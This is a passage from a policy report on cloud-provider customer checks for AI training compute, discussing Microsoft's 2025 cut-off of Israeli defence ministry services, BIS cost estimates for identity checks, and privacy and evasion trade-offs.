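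A customer can split its work among several providers, so each sees only a part. Splitting slows work on a very large model because the chips must exchange data constantly, and providers could detect some cases by sharing information. A customer developing a small object-detection model does not need to split the work, since the whole job already looks ordinary to a provider.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

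In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a military customer without looking at the customer's data. The case began on 6 August, when The Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Part of the archive was in a data centre in the Netherlands.

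Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In May, the company said a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. After the August report, it opened a new review with an outside law firm.

On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the reviewers had examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, e-mails and messages, and had not opened the customer's content. The records supported parts of the newspaper's account, in particular the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

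The records could show how much storage the ministry, a customer Microsoft knew well, had bought and where that storage was, but not that the files were phone calls. Smith credited the journalists' sources with information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments to customers.

Stricter identity checks would have made little difference, since Microsoft already knew that its customer was the defence ministry. It did not know what the ministry was using its services for. The size of the archive also made the case easier for reviewers. The Guardian put it at up to 8,000 terabytes, about four million times the size of the VisDrone image collection. A military customer fine-tuning a drone detector would leave much less for reviewers to find.

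The decision also came late. The Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could stop providing its services, but it could not take back the data or anything the unit had learned from it. Similarly, a provider cannot take back trained weights that a customer has already downloaded.

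### Cost, privacy and lost customers

The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that cloud companies vehemently opposed the 2024 proposal, arguing that it would be expensive and that skilled attackers would get past it with false identities. ITIF, a Washington technology-policy institute, added in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that identity checks could draw staff away from finding attacks. It cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts and went undetected for a long time.

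BIS estimated the cost to American companies at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many companies resell cloud services. The low figure is based on 25 providers, and the high one on 1,837 firms, including every American telecommunications reseller.

A customer check adds proportionally more to the cost of a small job than a large one. BIS expected identification and record-keeping to take an employee 20 minutes on average. If that employee costs $30 an hour, the check costs $10, more than eight times the estimated $1.20 for fine-tuning YOLO26s on VisDrone. A provider can spread the cost over a customer's later jobs, but many small customers never come back.

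BIS responded by allowing providers to design checks to match their own risks, American resellers to adopt a larger provider's programme, and companies with good measures against abuse to apply for an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) supported the exemption, arguing that security practices would work better than customer identification. That is plausible for hacking, because a provider may be able to detect an attack in progress. But training AI for a weapon involves no attack while the job runs, so security monitoring has little to detect.

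Customers can use false identities to pass a check that consists of only a form and a bank card. This is harder for large customers, who have to explain where millions of dollars came from and may have to meet the provider's staff. Even an imperfect check leaves records that investigators can use later, unless the customer falsified all of them.

Privacy concerns are harder to resolve. Identity documents are valuable to thieves, and detailed measurements of a machine could reveal something about a customer's confidential work. European customers may also object to an American company reporting on them to the US government, and European courts have twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues propose limiting reports to cases where a provider has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For customers in allied countries, the provider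 could report to the customer's own government. These measures would reduce the intrusion but require agreements between governments.

Customers can avoid the checks by switching to providers that don't require them. Companies that commented on BIS's plans warned that foreign customers might move to foreign providers, and that US providers would then lose both the revenue and the records. Common international standards would reduce the incentive to switch, and Heim and colleagues consider them essential. The United States also has some influence over foreign providers that need American chips, and it used that influence in the November 2026 rule.

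Heim and colleagues also propose examining only the few customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models. This would limit the cost, the intrusion and the number of customers with a reason to leave, but it would also exempt almost everyone who trains software for small drones.
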